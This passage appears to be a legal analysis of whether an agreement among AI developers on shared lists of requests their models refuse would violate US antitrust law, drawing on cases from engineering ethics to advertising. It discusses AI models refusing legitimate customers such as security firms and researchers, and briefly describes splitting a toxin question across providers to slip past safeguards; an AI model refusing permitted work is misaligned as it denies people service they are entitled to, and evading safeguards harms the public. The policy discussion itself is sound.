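The developers' favourite precedent would be *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wiring. Most conduit was steel. A maker of plastic conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the association's model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its 1980 meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court rejected the steel side's claim that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying and so immune from antitrust law.

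In reaching that result, the Court made general remarks about standards. O'Keefe quotes them and notes that they were dicta, meaning the Court did not need them to decide the case. The Court warned that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. But it added that private safety standards can have significant procompetitive advantages if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedure keeps members with an economic interest in stifling competition from biasing the outcome. Most lower courts therefore judge standards under the rule of reason.

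So the way the developers draw up a floor could affect which rule a court applies to it. For Floor B, they could ask biosecurity specialists with no stake in any developer to decide which laboratory instructions bring a novice closer to a weapon, and to publish their reasons as far as they safely can. A vaccine researcher whose request is refused should be able to appeal. If the four companies' own product managers wrote the list, a court might suspect that the largest company had listed whatever its smaller rivals did better. No procedure would help Floor C much, because no expert can say objectively how explicit a novel may be or how much political persuasion is too much.

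Even a well-made floor goes further than most technical standards, because it removes part of what customers can buy. The Court's remark about agreeing not to make certain products fits a floor closely, so the developers can expect a challenger to quote the same paragraph.

### Using the floor against outsiders

So far the floor binds only the companies that signed it. They might also want to pressure the outsider, whose 5 percent of the market is the obvious gap in their safety plan, and doing so would change the analysis.

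In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company had twice submitted its gas heater to the American Gas Association's laboratory without getting the seal of approval. It alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas utilities belonging to the association refused to supply gas for use in unapproved heaters. Such a refusal would make the heater useless even to buyers who didn't mind the missing seal. The Supreme Court held that the company had stated a valid claim.

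An association can also be liable for what its volunteers do in its name, as the Supreme Court held in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by then. Hydrolevel, a small firm, had begun to sell a new safety device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of the dominant maker of such devices sat on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman replied on the society's letterhead, suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The dominant maker's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable even though it had not known of the scheme and gained nothing from it. An AI industry body that let developers' employees interpret a list of refusals would run the same risk each time one of them ruled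 that a rival's model did not meet the list.

The AMA's dispute with chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, was about outright exclusion. The AMA's ethics code told doctors to practise on a scientific basis and not to "voluntarily professionally associate" with anyone who did otherwise, and the AMA applied this to chiropractors. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued, and a jury found for the AMA, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The court accepted that the AMA's concern for patients was enough to escape the per se rule. It also allowed the AMA to defend its conduct as based on a sincere and reasonable concern for scientific care, provided the AMA could not have met that concern in a way that restricted competition less.

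The AMA failed to establish the defence. The trial judge found that it had conducted an illegal boycott, partly because it had not shown that a milder measure, such as educating the public, would have failed. In *Wilk v. AMA* (Manion, 1990), the appeals court upheld her finding and her injunction. The two appeals suggest that developers who claim a safety purpose may get the longer inquiry, but will still have to show why they needed a boycott.

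A year earlier, the same court, the Seventh Circuit, had reached the opposite result in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989). In 1980 the Academy, an association of more than 9,400 eye doctors, issued a press release that called a new operation for short-sightedness "experimental" and urged caution until there was more research. Eight surgeons who performed the operation sued. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "there can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The Academy had not told its members to stop operating, disciplined those who continued, or asked hospitals and insurers to withhold support. One of the eight surgeons performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 in 1983. Easterbrook wrote that if the press release was wrong, the remedy was more speech.

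Easterbrook listed the engineers' case among those with an enforcement device. He overstated it a little in suggesting that the engineers had boycotted colleagues who did not comply, since Judge Smith had found letters, telegrams and a hearing, but no expulsions. The better distinction seems to be that the engineers' code prohibited conduct, while the Academy only stated its opinion. Easterbrook also relied on there being thousands of eye doctors, any of whom could step in if another stopped operating. With four developers, a court might examine more closely whether a shared opinion was really a joint decision.

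Applied to a developer that has not adopted the floor, the cases suggest roughly this:

| What the participants do | Nearest case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Publish their view that its model is unsafe | Schachar | No restraint, if everyone remains free to deal with it |
| Agree with cloud companies that it gets no computing without their safety certificate | Radiant Burners | A valid claim under section 1 |
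| Forbid their staff to work with it | Wilk | Rule of reason, with the burden on the participants to show that nothing milder would do |
| Shut it out of a shared model or data centre that it needs in order to compete | Northwest Wholesale Stationers | Possibly the per se rule |

Of these, cloud services create the greatest legal risk for the participants. A small developer may rent its computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell their own frontier models or hold large stakes in companies that do. If they agreed to rent only to companies that had adopted the floor, a developer that hadn't would be in the same position as the heater company whose heaters were denied gas.

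### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has already drawn this kind of complaint. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos to the public because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It instead gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, to find and fix flaws in systems the internet depends on.

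Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the arrangement might break section 1. Google could secure its browser while smaller rivals waited, and CrowdStrike had the model while smaller security firms did not. She argued that a court could treat this as a concerted refusal to deal, possibly illegal per se, and that exchanging technical data and best practices might align the members' behaviour in other ways. She proposed that the group ask the Justice Department for its view.

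Singh's worry about shared information is reasonable, but she doesn't show that there was a boycott. That would require the members to have agreed with one another, or with Anthropic at their urging, to keep others out. If Anthropic chose its customers on its own, it did much what any seller does with a scarce product. Singh is right that nobody outside knew how Anthropic had picked the members, and that the absence of OpenAI and Meta looked odd.

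Glasswing is not a refusal floor, because it limits who may use one model and does not govern what other developers' models decline. But if the four developers pooled their best security models and admitted only companies that had adopted Floor B, an excluded rival could use most of Singh's argument. The rival could also point to an agreement among the developers, which Singh's argument lacks.

### The advertisers' "brand safety floor"

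The nearest modern parallel comes from advertising, where the competitors called their agreement a floor. Advertising agencies buy space on websites for their clients, most of whom do not want their products to appear beside violent or hateful material. Agencies can compete on how well they prevent this. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, the FTC alleged that from 2018 the six largest agencies worked through two trade bodies to define categories of content "not appropriate for any advertising support". One of the bodies was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers.

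The FTC first dealt with the practice in September 2025, when two of the six, Omnicom and IPG, wanted to merge. As a condition of the merger, its order barred them from agreements that would steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics, according to Steptoe's *Antitrust Market Power and First Amendment Issues*. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled at once. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six. A federal court in Texas has approved all four settlements. Columbia Gorge News reported that the April orders run for ten years, and the Miami Herald reported that the advertising agencies admitted no wrongdoing.

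The FTC's account of the harm applies almost unchanged to AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agreement had deprived advertisers of "differentiated brand-safety standards" suited to their needs. A customer of the four developers could similarly say that a floor deprives it of differentiated refusal policies.

Ferguson made a similar argument about social media in a 2024 concurring statement, before he became chairman. He wrote that platforms that colluded on censorship policies would in effect be agreeing not to compete on contract terms or product quality. He added that antitrust law generally does not forbid platforms from adopting similar policies independently.

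These statements are better evidence of what the FTC might prosecute than of what a court would decide. No judge has tested the theory in a contested trial. The April complaint went ahead on a single vote because one commissioner was recused. Its target was also political, since it accused the agencies of depriving "lawful but disfavored content" of money. Floor C, which covers political persuasion, would be an obvious next case. That criticism applies less to Floor B, though Ferguson's point about lost variety applies to it too.

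X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, has so far failed in a private lawsuit over the same advertising standards. It sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large brands in 2024, claiming that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott of its site. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on March 26, 2026, because X had not shown any harm of the kind antitrust law protects against, as reported in Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026) quotes her point that X had not claimed the boycott would let a competing platform corner the supply of advertising space.

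X appealed in April. In July it settled with the federation, which promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar. The appeal continued against the other companies, as Jacobs reported in *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, although Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) gave the impression that the whole case was over. The appeal was still pending on November 4, when Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

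The appeal matters to anyone refused service under a refusal floor. The economist John Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle was wrong to require a benefit to X's competitors, because when companies band together against a trading partner, the harm falls on that partner, as it did on the engineers' clients, the city of Washington and the Indiana insurers. He seems right about those three cases, but in all of them sellers combined against buyers. X was a seller whose buyers had stopped buying, so the appeals court may be able to uphold Boyle's ruling without weakening the claim of a refused AI customer, who is a buyer like the insurers. If the court adopts her reasoning more broadly, a security firm refused under Floor B might have to show that the floor helped one of the firm's own competitors. It could perhaps do so if a participating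 developer also sold security testing.

### Could a professional code carry the floor?

All of this assumes that companies make the agreement. O'Keefe suggested in 2021 that AI engineers might make it instead, through a professional body whose ethics code forbade them to build unsafe AI. He drew three conditions from the cases for getting the rule of reason:

1. A professional body adopts the rule.
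2. The rule does not directly affect price or the level of output.
3. The rule corrects a failure in the market, such as buyers' inability to judge what they are buying.

He thought such a code could plausibly meet all three. Engineering is a learned profession, a ban on defective products does not set a price, and engineers know far better than their clients whether an AI system is safe. He compared the ban with medical ethics codes that forbid unscientific treatments, and relied on the 1983 Wilk ruling to argue that such codes can escape the per se rule. He claimed only that there is a respectable argument for the longer inquiry, and did not argue that the code would survive it.

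O'Keefe also searched the ethics opinions of the National Society of Professional Engineers for rules that already restrain trade a little in the name of safety. One opinion held that an engineer should not remove emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, and another that a computer engineer should not write software that would understate a power plant's pollution. He knew of no antitrust suit against an engineering ethics rule except the one over competitive bidding, and inferred that safety rules for AI engineers would have some protection. The inference is rather weak, because few customers have a legitimate business need for a building without exit lights or for false pollution readings, so there was hardly anyone to bring a suit, whereas Floor B turns away customers whose needs are legitimate.

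The main objection is that frontier developers are companies selling products. The consulting engineers of the 1970s sold their own services and competed with one another for clients, whereas an engineer at OpenAI or Google is an employee whose employer does the competing. If her professional body forbids her to build a model that answers certain questions, her employer can give the job to a non-member. If the four employers agree to hire only members who follow the code, the companies again have a horizontal agreement, and a court is unlikely to overlook that just because an engineers' society wrote the code. O'Keefe's supporting argument, that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule, is also doubtful where they own shares in the company.

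O'Keefe's third condition raises a different problem for refusals. He says danger to the public cannot count as the market failure, because the benefits the law counts must go to the customers. Refusing to help with a pathogen mainly protects other people, so it does not meet this condition. The argument works better for a user who asks for medical or legal advice and cannot tell that the answer is wrong. O'Keefe's theory therefore supports a small part of Floor C more readily than Floor B, even though Floor C is the most contested of the three.

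In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes to remove the objection about companies by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would train to a common standard, follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and risk losing their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard of care. Employers could not get round an ethics rule by hiring someone outside the profession, because only licensed engineers could lawfully do the work.

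Sharma's main example is the many AI tools for diagnosing and managing COVID-19 that developers built hastily from poor data. Reviewers found basic errors in them, and hospitals had used some of them on patients. Licensing suits such failures because competent engineers would agree that the work was bad. It suits a refusal list less well, because equally competent engineers can disagree about which questions a model should answer. Sharma also discusses another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, who doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed standards to support even a professional standard of care. She replies that a young field arrives at such standards by forming a profession.

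A licence would not put the profession's rules beyond antitrust law either. Virginia's lawyers were licensed, and the Supreme Court still found their fee schedule unlawful. Sharma wants engineers to police themselves, but she recognises the danger of professional protectionism and includes a section in her article on countering it.

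## Third question: which safety reasons will a court accept?

Even under the rule of reason, a court would consider only certain kinds of reasons for a refusal floor. The developers would want to argue that some answers could help a person kill a great many people. The engineers also warned of danger to the public in 1978 and lost, so the success of the developers' argument depends heavily on exactly what the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider in that case.

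### Two readings of the engineers' case

On a broad reading of the case, a court would accept no safety reason. Congress chose competition, so competitors who think the public needs protection from what they sell have to ask Congress to provide it.

On a narrow reading, Justice Stevens rejected only the argument that competition itself is dangerous, so competitors may still agree not to do specific unsafe things. Engineers, for example, could not ban competitive bidding to stop their colleagues from skimping on tests, but they might be able to agree never to approve a bridge without a load test, because that rule would protect drivers even if engineers kept undercutting one another's prices.

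Stevens's wording mostly fits the narrow reading. In a passage that O'Keefe quotes, Stevens would not consider the threat to public safety "that competition poses", which is different from a threat that a product poses. He also called the society's equation of competition with safety hazards "simply too broad", which would be an odd criticism if a more limited argument were also bound to fail.

Stevens's remarks about dangerous goods are harder to reconcile with the narrow reading, because the danger of a badly made drug comes from the drug itself. A defender of that reading could answer that Stevens was refusing to exempt whole industries, whereas developers who agree to forbid a few answers still compete on everything else. That is a fair interpretation of the passage, but a judge could easily adopt the other one.

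Some lower courts have been willing to consider safety reasons for rules against a dangerous act. In the chiropractors' case of 1983, the court let the AMA defend its rule as concern for scientific care. In 1986, a federal trial court in Illinois considered an American College of Surgeons rule that barred surgeons from operating and then leaving the aftercare to other doctors. The court said that the rule of reason applies to ethics rules that set standards of care without reference to the members' economic interests. Both rules, however, concerned patients, who are the doctors' customers.

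Antitrust specialists still disagree about how much the engineers' case rules out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects anonymous answers from a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. One contributor objected to letting agencies or courts offset harm to competition with benefits of another kind, and wrote that the engineers' case "arguably" precludes it. The same contributor feared that accepting safety as a reason would lead to accepting whatever other social aims were in fashion. The objection applies equally to refusals, since a judge who weighed lost sales against a lower risk of an epidemic would be balancing in that way.

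### Why the college athletes' case matters

The Supreme Court discussed the engineers' case again in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The NCAA, which had lost the television case in 1984, limited what colleges could give their athletes. A trial judge upheld its limits on pay unrelated to education but struck down those on education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships and paid internships. The NCAA appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled against it 9–0.

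The NCAA had argued that colleges are not commercial enterprises and that amateur sport is part of their educational mission. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the Court had regularly refused special treatment for restraints said to serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition." He gave two examples, the engineers' ban on bids and the Washington lawyers' strike, and told the NCAA to take its case for an exemption to Congress.

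But the trial judge did accept that some limits on pay might help viewers tell college sport from professional sport, which gives them more choice. The NCAA could therefore argue that customers want amateurism, but not that amateurism is good for society.

The choice between the two readings therefore matters less than it first appears. Even if the narrow reading is right and competitors may agree to ban a dangerous act, they still need a procompetitive justification for the ban once a challenger has shown harm to competition. After *Alston*, the developers have to show that the ban gives buyers a better market, not only that it saves lives.

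### Who has to benefit

O'Keefe distinguishes benefits to customers, which count, from benefits to the public, which do not. He bases this on the California dentists' case, where the possible benefits of the advertising rules went to patients. He adds that fixing market failures in general does not excuse an anticompetitive agreement.

Often the distinction makes no difference, because a safer product protects both the buyer and everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. If carmakers agreed on a minimum standard for brakes, they could defend it by its benefits to drivers alone. But a refusal to explain how to make a virus more infectious protects only other people and does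 not benefit the person who asked.

Some customers want refusals. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website does not want it to write malicious software for a visitor, so developers can compete on how well their models refuse. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California accepted security and privacy as procompetitive reasons for Apple's control over iPhone apps, partly because buyers who preferred an open system could get an Android phone. That reasoning helps a single developer that sells an unusually cautious model much more than it helps a shared floor, which takes away the choice between cautious and permissive models.

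The developers could also argue that the floor protects their customers, since a pandemic would kill subscribers too. If the four developers' 10 million subscribers all lived in the United States, they would be about 3 percent of the 340 million people the floor protects there. Those subscribers would benefit as people who can fall ill, just like their neighbours, and not as buyers of AI. Factories that agreed to close on alternate weeks could make the same argument, because their customers would breathe cleaner air.

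Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, spread over many people and borne largely by outsiders to any transaction. He thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward pauses that follow failed safety tests. The same could be true of refusals. But danger to outsiders is not new in this area of law. The engineers' society was also speaking for strangers in 1978, since most people who drive over a bridge did not hire the engineer. AI differs in scale, because an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than any bridge collapse. No Supreme Court case has tested whether a large enough danger changes the rule. A judge might find such a danger very hard to ignore, but Stevens's test provides no obvious way to take it into account.

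### The more generous approach: MIT's financial aid

Developers who want a court to take a wider view of benefits would cite *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. From 1958 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities agreed to base financial aid only on need. They also met every spring to compare their offers to students admitted by more than one of them. If one university thought a family could pay $8,000 a year and another thought $10,000, they resolved the difference so that price would not sway the student. The Justice Department sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, and MIT went to trial and lost.

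The Third Circuit agreed with the government that setting the net price of a degree is commerce, but ordered a fuller hearing of MIT's reasons. MIT said that without the agreement, universities would use their aid money to outbid one another for the most brilliant applicants, leaving less for students who could not otherwise attend. The court distinguished this from the engineers' case, in which the engineers had taken a choice away from clients on the ground that clients might choose badly. MIT claimed to be giving a choice to students who would otherwise have none. If that was true, the court wrote, the agreement might merely "regulate competition in order to enhance it" and also produce social benefits.

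MIT never had to prove it, because the government settled with the university later that year. The decision therefore requires a trial judge to consider the argument but does not hold that the agreement was lawful. Courts in California, where the subscribers' suit is pending, do not have to follow the decision. *Alston* has probably weakened its favorable remarks about the social value of education, but not the argument about wider choice.

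A developer does not need a shared refusal floor to release a more capable model to the public, so it would be hard to defend the floor as a way to widen choice. The developer can make its own model refuse dangerous requests without an agreement, and its rivals' refusals do not make that model any safer to release. Shared warnings about users who try to evade safeguards might make release safer. A court could count the resulting access to more capable models as a benefit to buyers, but this would justify only the warnings.

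### Harm in one market, gains in another

Even a benefit to competition may not count if it arises in a different market from the harm. In *United States v. Topco* (1972), small and medium-sized supermarket chains had divided up territories for their shared store brands. They said this helped them compete with the national chains. The Supreme Court held that private parties may not sacrifice competition in one part of the economy to promote it in another, and that such a trade is for Congress to make. It had taken a similar position on bank mergers in 1963.

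The rule has become less certain since then. In *Alston*, the NCAA defended its limits on athletes' benefits by pointing to their effect on viewers, who are in a different market. Some outside briefs urged the Court to stop defendants from using benefits in one market to justify harm in another, but the Court did not decide the point because the athletes had not raised it. The appeals court in the Apple case did not settle it either. The American Express case does not help the developers much, since the victims of an epidemic, unlike cardholders, take no part in the transaction.

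Floor B might produce gains in other markets. Fewer attacks on hospital computers would let hospitals treat more patients, and insurers would pay fewer claims. If the court follows *Topco*, these gains cannot offset the harm to the security firm that can no longer buy a network test. If the court lets gains in one market offset harm in another, the developers could at least bring evidence of them. Preventing deaths from disease is not a gain in any market, and neither approach gives the developers an easy way to count it.

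### Does preventing a catastrophe raise output?

In the September 2026 debate, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a way around this. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argued in a LinkedIn post that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and favour competition, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints. He was writing about the proposed slowdown, but both arguments could apply to shared refusal rules.

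The claim about output fits what *Alston* seems to require, because it expresses a social benefit as an economic one. In the invented market, Floor B removes 20,000 of 100 million daily requests, or 0.02 percent. Suppose a disaster caused by misuse would shut down all four developers for a year. The floor would then raise expected output if it cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, which is not a large reduction to expect from a safety rule.

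A court would probably still hesitate, because nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. The engineers could have made the same claim, since a collapsed bridge is bad for bridge builders. If that claim were enough, they might have won. The total also doesn't show that the security firm loses nearly all its suppliers so that other customers can be a little more confident of keeping theirs.

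An ancillary restraint must serve a joint project, as the baker's promise not to compete served the sale of his bakery. Four developers who agree only to refuse certain requests have no such project. They would have one if they built a common system for checking biologists' identities and purposes, and agreed to send detailed laboratory questions through it. Refusing those questions from unchecked users might then be reasonably necessary, because nobody would bother with the checks if another developer answered without them. Lawrence's argument supports that arrangement much better than it supports a bare list of refusals.

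### How the developers describe the plan

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the way the laboratories talk has put them in a difficult position. According to Clubic, he said that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at its intention. The companies could instead have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* draws a similar contrast between a promise to slow down together and a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

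For refusals, the equivalent would be a joint test of how much a model helps a novice with dangerous work. Each developer would run the test and then decide for itself what to refuse, so customers would still see different policies. A developer might train its model to decline, admit only verified users, or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) favours cooperation on safety and recommends structuring that cooperation so that it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. A joint test could meet that condition, but a refusal floor cannot meet it fully because the participants agree to stop supplying something.

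Better wording helps only if it describes a different agreement. If the test has a pass mark, and any model that answers a listed question fails, the developers have agreed on a floor even if they call it a protocol. Bergmayer's point about economists then counts against them, because customers lose the same answers under either name. Another contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and a judge who knows that history will look past the document's title.

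### Agreements to hold quality down

Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned of a different danger. According to Clubic, he said that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the laboratories to a charge of fixing quality, meaning that competitors had agreed not to improve their products. A floor sets a minimum level of caution, so on paper it is the opposite of such an agreement, but the history of the American car industry shows how a shared minimum can become a shared maximum.

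By the 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhausts. In response, the carmakers agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since at least 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and fitting the equipment. It alleged that they had agreed that none of them would publicise a solution before the others, and that all would install new devices on the same date.

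One episode involved a California law that would require exhaust controls once the state had approved enough devices. The government alleged that the carmakers agreed to delay installing the controls until their 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license the shared patents to others royalty-free. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. The European Commission has since fined carmakers over a similar agreement.

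The carmakers had two incentives to make the alleged agreement. A driver gains almost nothing from cleaning up his own exhaust, so a carmaker could not charge much for a device that did it. The first company to fit one would also have shown the regulator that it was possible, which would have led to a requirement for everyone, so each company was better off if none went first. Safeguards against the misuse of AI models create similar incentives. Most customers will not pay extra to stop strangers from misusing a model, and a developer that builds a much better filter for dangerous biology shows Congress what it could require of the others.

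A floor could therefore become a ceiling without anyone rewriting it. Suppose one developer wants its model to refuse a kind of question that is not on the list. The other developers on the joint committee ask it to wait until all four are ready, or to say nothing publicly that would make their models look reckless. Each request sounds collegial, but agreeing to it would be close to what the government alleged in 1969. To avoid this, the developers would need to state in the agreement that each of them may refuse more than the floor requires, advertise that it does so, and introduce better safeguards on its own schedule. Brookings similarly proposes that the market should reward companies for exceeding a baseline, not only for meeting it.

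The smog case gives developers no precedent for reducing competition to benefit strangers. They may be tempted to argue from it that antitrust law protects strangers, since most of the people who breathed the smog had not bought the cars. But the government sued to restore competition, and cleaner air would have followed from that, whereas a refusal floor would benefit strangers by reducing competition.

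### Could each developer simply refuse alone?

If the developers establish a valid justification, the challenger can still win by showing a less restrictive alternative. Under *Alston*, that alternative must be substantially less restrictive. Gorsuch wrote that businesses do not have to choose the least restrictive means imaginable and that judges should not object to small differences.

The obvious less restrictive alternative to the agreement is for each developer to refuse on its own. That is lawful, and the developers already do much of it, so a challenger would ask what the agreement adds.

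The developers would answer that if one of them refuses a customer, the customer goes to another who doesn't. Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, described the general problem in 2019. Companies would all be better off if they all invested in safety, but each expects to gain by cutting back while the others don't, so they all cut back. Their paper is mostly about racing to build a system first, but they also mention the revenue a company loses when it declines to build a kind of facial recognition because it might harm civil liberties.

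Suppose the requests under Floor B are worth $40 million a year, shared equally among the four developers. Suppose also that as long as anyone answers them, each developer faces an expected loss of $15 million a year from the scandal and regulation that a disaster would bring. The possible results for one developer are these:

| What the developers do | Result for one developer, per year |
|---|---|
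| All four answer | $10 million − $15 million = −$5 million |
| It refuses, the other three answer | $0 − $15 million = −$15 million |
| All four refuse | $0 |
| It answers, the other three refuse | $40 million − $15 million = $25 million |

All four developers would rather refuse together than answer together, but each does better by answering, whatever the others do. Refusing alone costs a developer $10 million and makes nobody safer. If the real figures are anything like these, individual refusal would not achieve the same benefit as joint refusal.

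But this is the engineers' argument again, with competition for $40 million of business in place of competition for fees. A court might let the developers make it at this step if they had already established a benefit to buyers on other grounds, because they would then be explaining why the alternative fails rather than why competition is bad. A judge who holds the broad reading is unlikely to accept that distinction.

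A developer would also need evidence that competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues conceded that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent, which would make that pressure weaker too. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered the call for a slowdown by saying that laboratories already have strong reasons to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is more convincing for products that endanger the buyer than for answers that endanger somebody else. Still, most developers refuse to help with biological weapons without any agreement to do so, so competition has not yet made them drop that rule. To prove its case, a developer would need to show that it or a rival had loosened a rule to keep customers.

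Developers have other options between refusing alone and agreeing on a list. Felstead's catalogue of possible cooperation includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents and near-misses, sharing safety methods and pooling computing power for safety work. Suppose someone splits a question about a toxin into four harmless-looking parts and sends one to each developer. If the first company to notice promptly warned the others, they could block the account, and chemists with ordinary questions would lose nothing. The developers would have to explain why measures like these are not enough.

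### If customers can go elsewhere, so can attackers

Open-weight models, whose makers publish them for anyone to run and alter, complicate the developers' defense. If a refused customer can easily switch to one, the floor does little harm to competition. That helps the developers at the first step, where the challenger has to prove harm. But a would-be attacker can switch too, so the floor gives little protection, which weakens the developers' case at the second step. If they argue instead that nothing else on the market is nearly as good, the floor looks useful, but they also concede that refused customers have no comparable alternative.

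Honest users and attackers may not be equally able to switch to an open-weight model. Suppose that of the 20,000 daily requests under Floor B, 19,900 come from honest users and 100 from attackers. If nine in ten of each group can switch, the floor leaves 1,990 honest requests unanswered and stops 10 dangerous ones. Now suppose that security firms' contracts forbid them to put client data into a model that nobody vouches for, so that only three in ten honest users can switch, while nine in ten attackers still can. The floor then leaves 13,930 honest requests unanswered and still stops only 10 dangerous ones.

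The floor could also stop mainly dangerous users, because running and altering a large model takes equipment and skill that a hospital laboratory may have and a lone amateur with a grievance may lack. In that case it would do a good deal of good with little harm to competition. So the developers may be consistent when they say that customers have alternatives and that the floor still works, but they would need evidence on who switches and who gives up. One dangerous answer could also matter more than many thousands of lost sales, although, for the reasons above, a court may refuse to weigh the two against each other.

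### Floors A, B and C under the rule of reason

No court appears to have ruled on a refusal floor. The closest pending case, reported in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, concerns an alleged agreement to slow development. The analysis below is an estimate based on cases about other industries, and it assumes that the court has already decided not to apply the per se rule to the developers.

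Floor A, which covers material that is illegal to produce, should survive the first step. A challenger has to show harm to competition, and nobody has a right to competition in the supply of sexual images of children. The developers would then not need a justification, and the court would not reach the question of alternatives. They could lose this advantage by extending the list to related lawful material, such as medical photographs or a novel about abuse, or by setting out to punish outsiders who answer. The dress designers could not punish outsiders even assuming the copying they opposed was illegal.

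Floor B, on pathogens and computer intrusion, would probably be vulnerable at the first step. A security firm can name the service it has lost, and four sellers with 95 percent of the market agreed to withdraw it. The developers' best answer is that specialists, ordinary software and open-weight models are good substitutes, but whether they are is a question of fact. The challenge may be harder for pathogens, because few laboratories may have been buying such help from a model, and developers who already declined to give it withdrew nothing by signing.

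Floor B is weakest at the second step. Its main benefit goes to people who are not customers, and neither the narrow reading of the engineers' case nor the *Brown University* decision clearly lets the developers count that benefit. Lawrence's argument about output would be worth making but is untested. Floor B does benefit businesses that want a cautious model, although each developer can already sell them one. If a judge did accept some justification, the third step would depend largely on verified access. A scheme that lets a vaccine researcher or a licensed security tester through would give most of the protection and do much less harm, so a floor without such a scheme looks hard to defend.

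The contested uses in Floor C make the challenger's first step easy. Many customers want political writing, adult fiction or advice about a lease, and developers now compete partly on how freely their models supply them. A shared refusal to write adult fiction has almost no justification that a court could recognise, since the adults who buy it know what they are getting. Political persuasion and government surveillance may harm people other than the customer, so refusing them raises the same problem as Floor B, but there is less agreement about how serious the harm is.

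Of the refusals in Floor C, those covering medical and legal advice have the most respectable reason behind them, which is buyers' ignorance. But the California dentists limited only what members could claim, and went on treating patients. The Indiana dentists, who withheld X-rays, argued that they were protecting the quality of care, and lost. The legal scholars Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, whom O'Keefe quotes, explain that the Court rejected this defence in principle because the defence assumed that informed customers would choose badly. Instead of refusing a patient's question, developers could answer it and inform her by publishing how often their models get medical questions wrong, attaching a warning, or telling her when to see a doctor.

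## How European law treats ethics rules and shared minimum standards

An American court would find it hard to consider how a shared minimum standard for refusals protects third parties. European competition law gives developers more room to argue for that protection. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), an early and detailed study of cooperation between AI companies, explains that European law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the European Union, including American ones. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €2 billion, and private claims can exceed the fine.

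### Article 101

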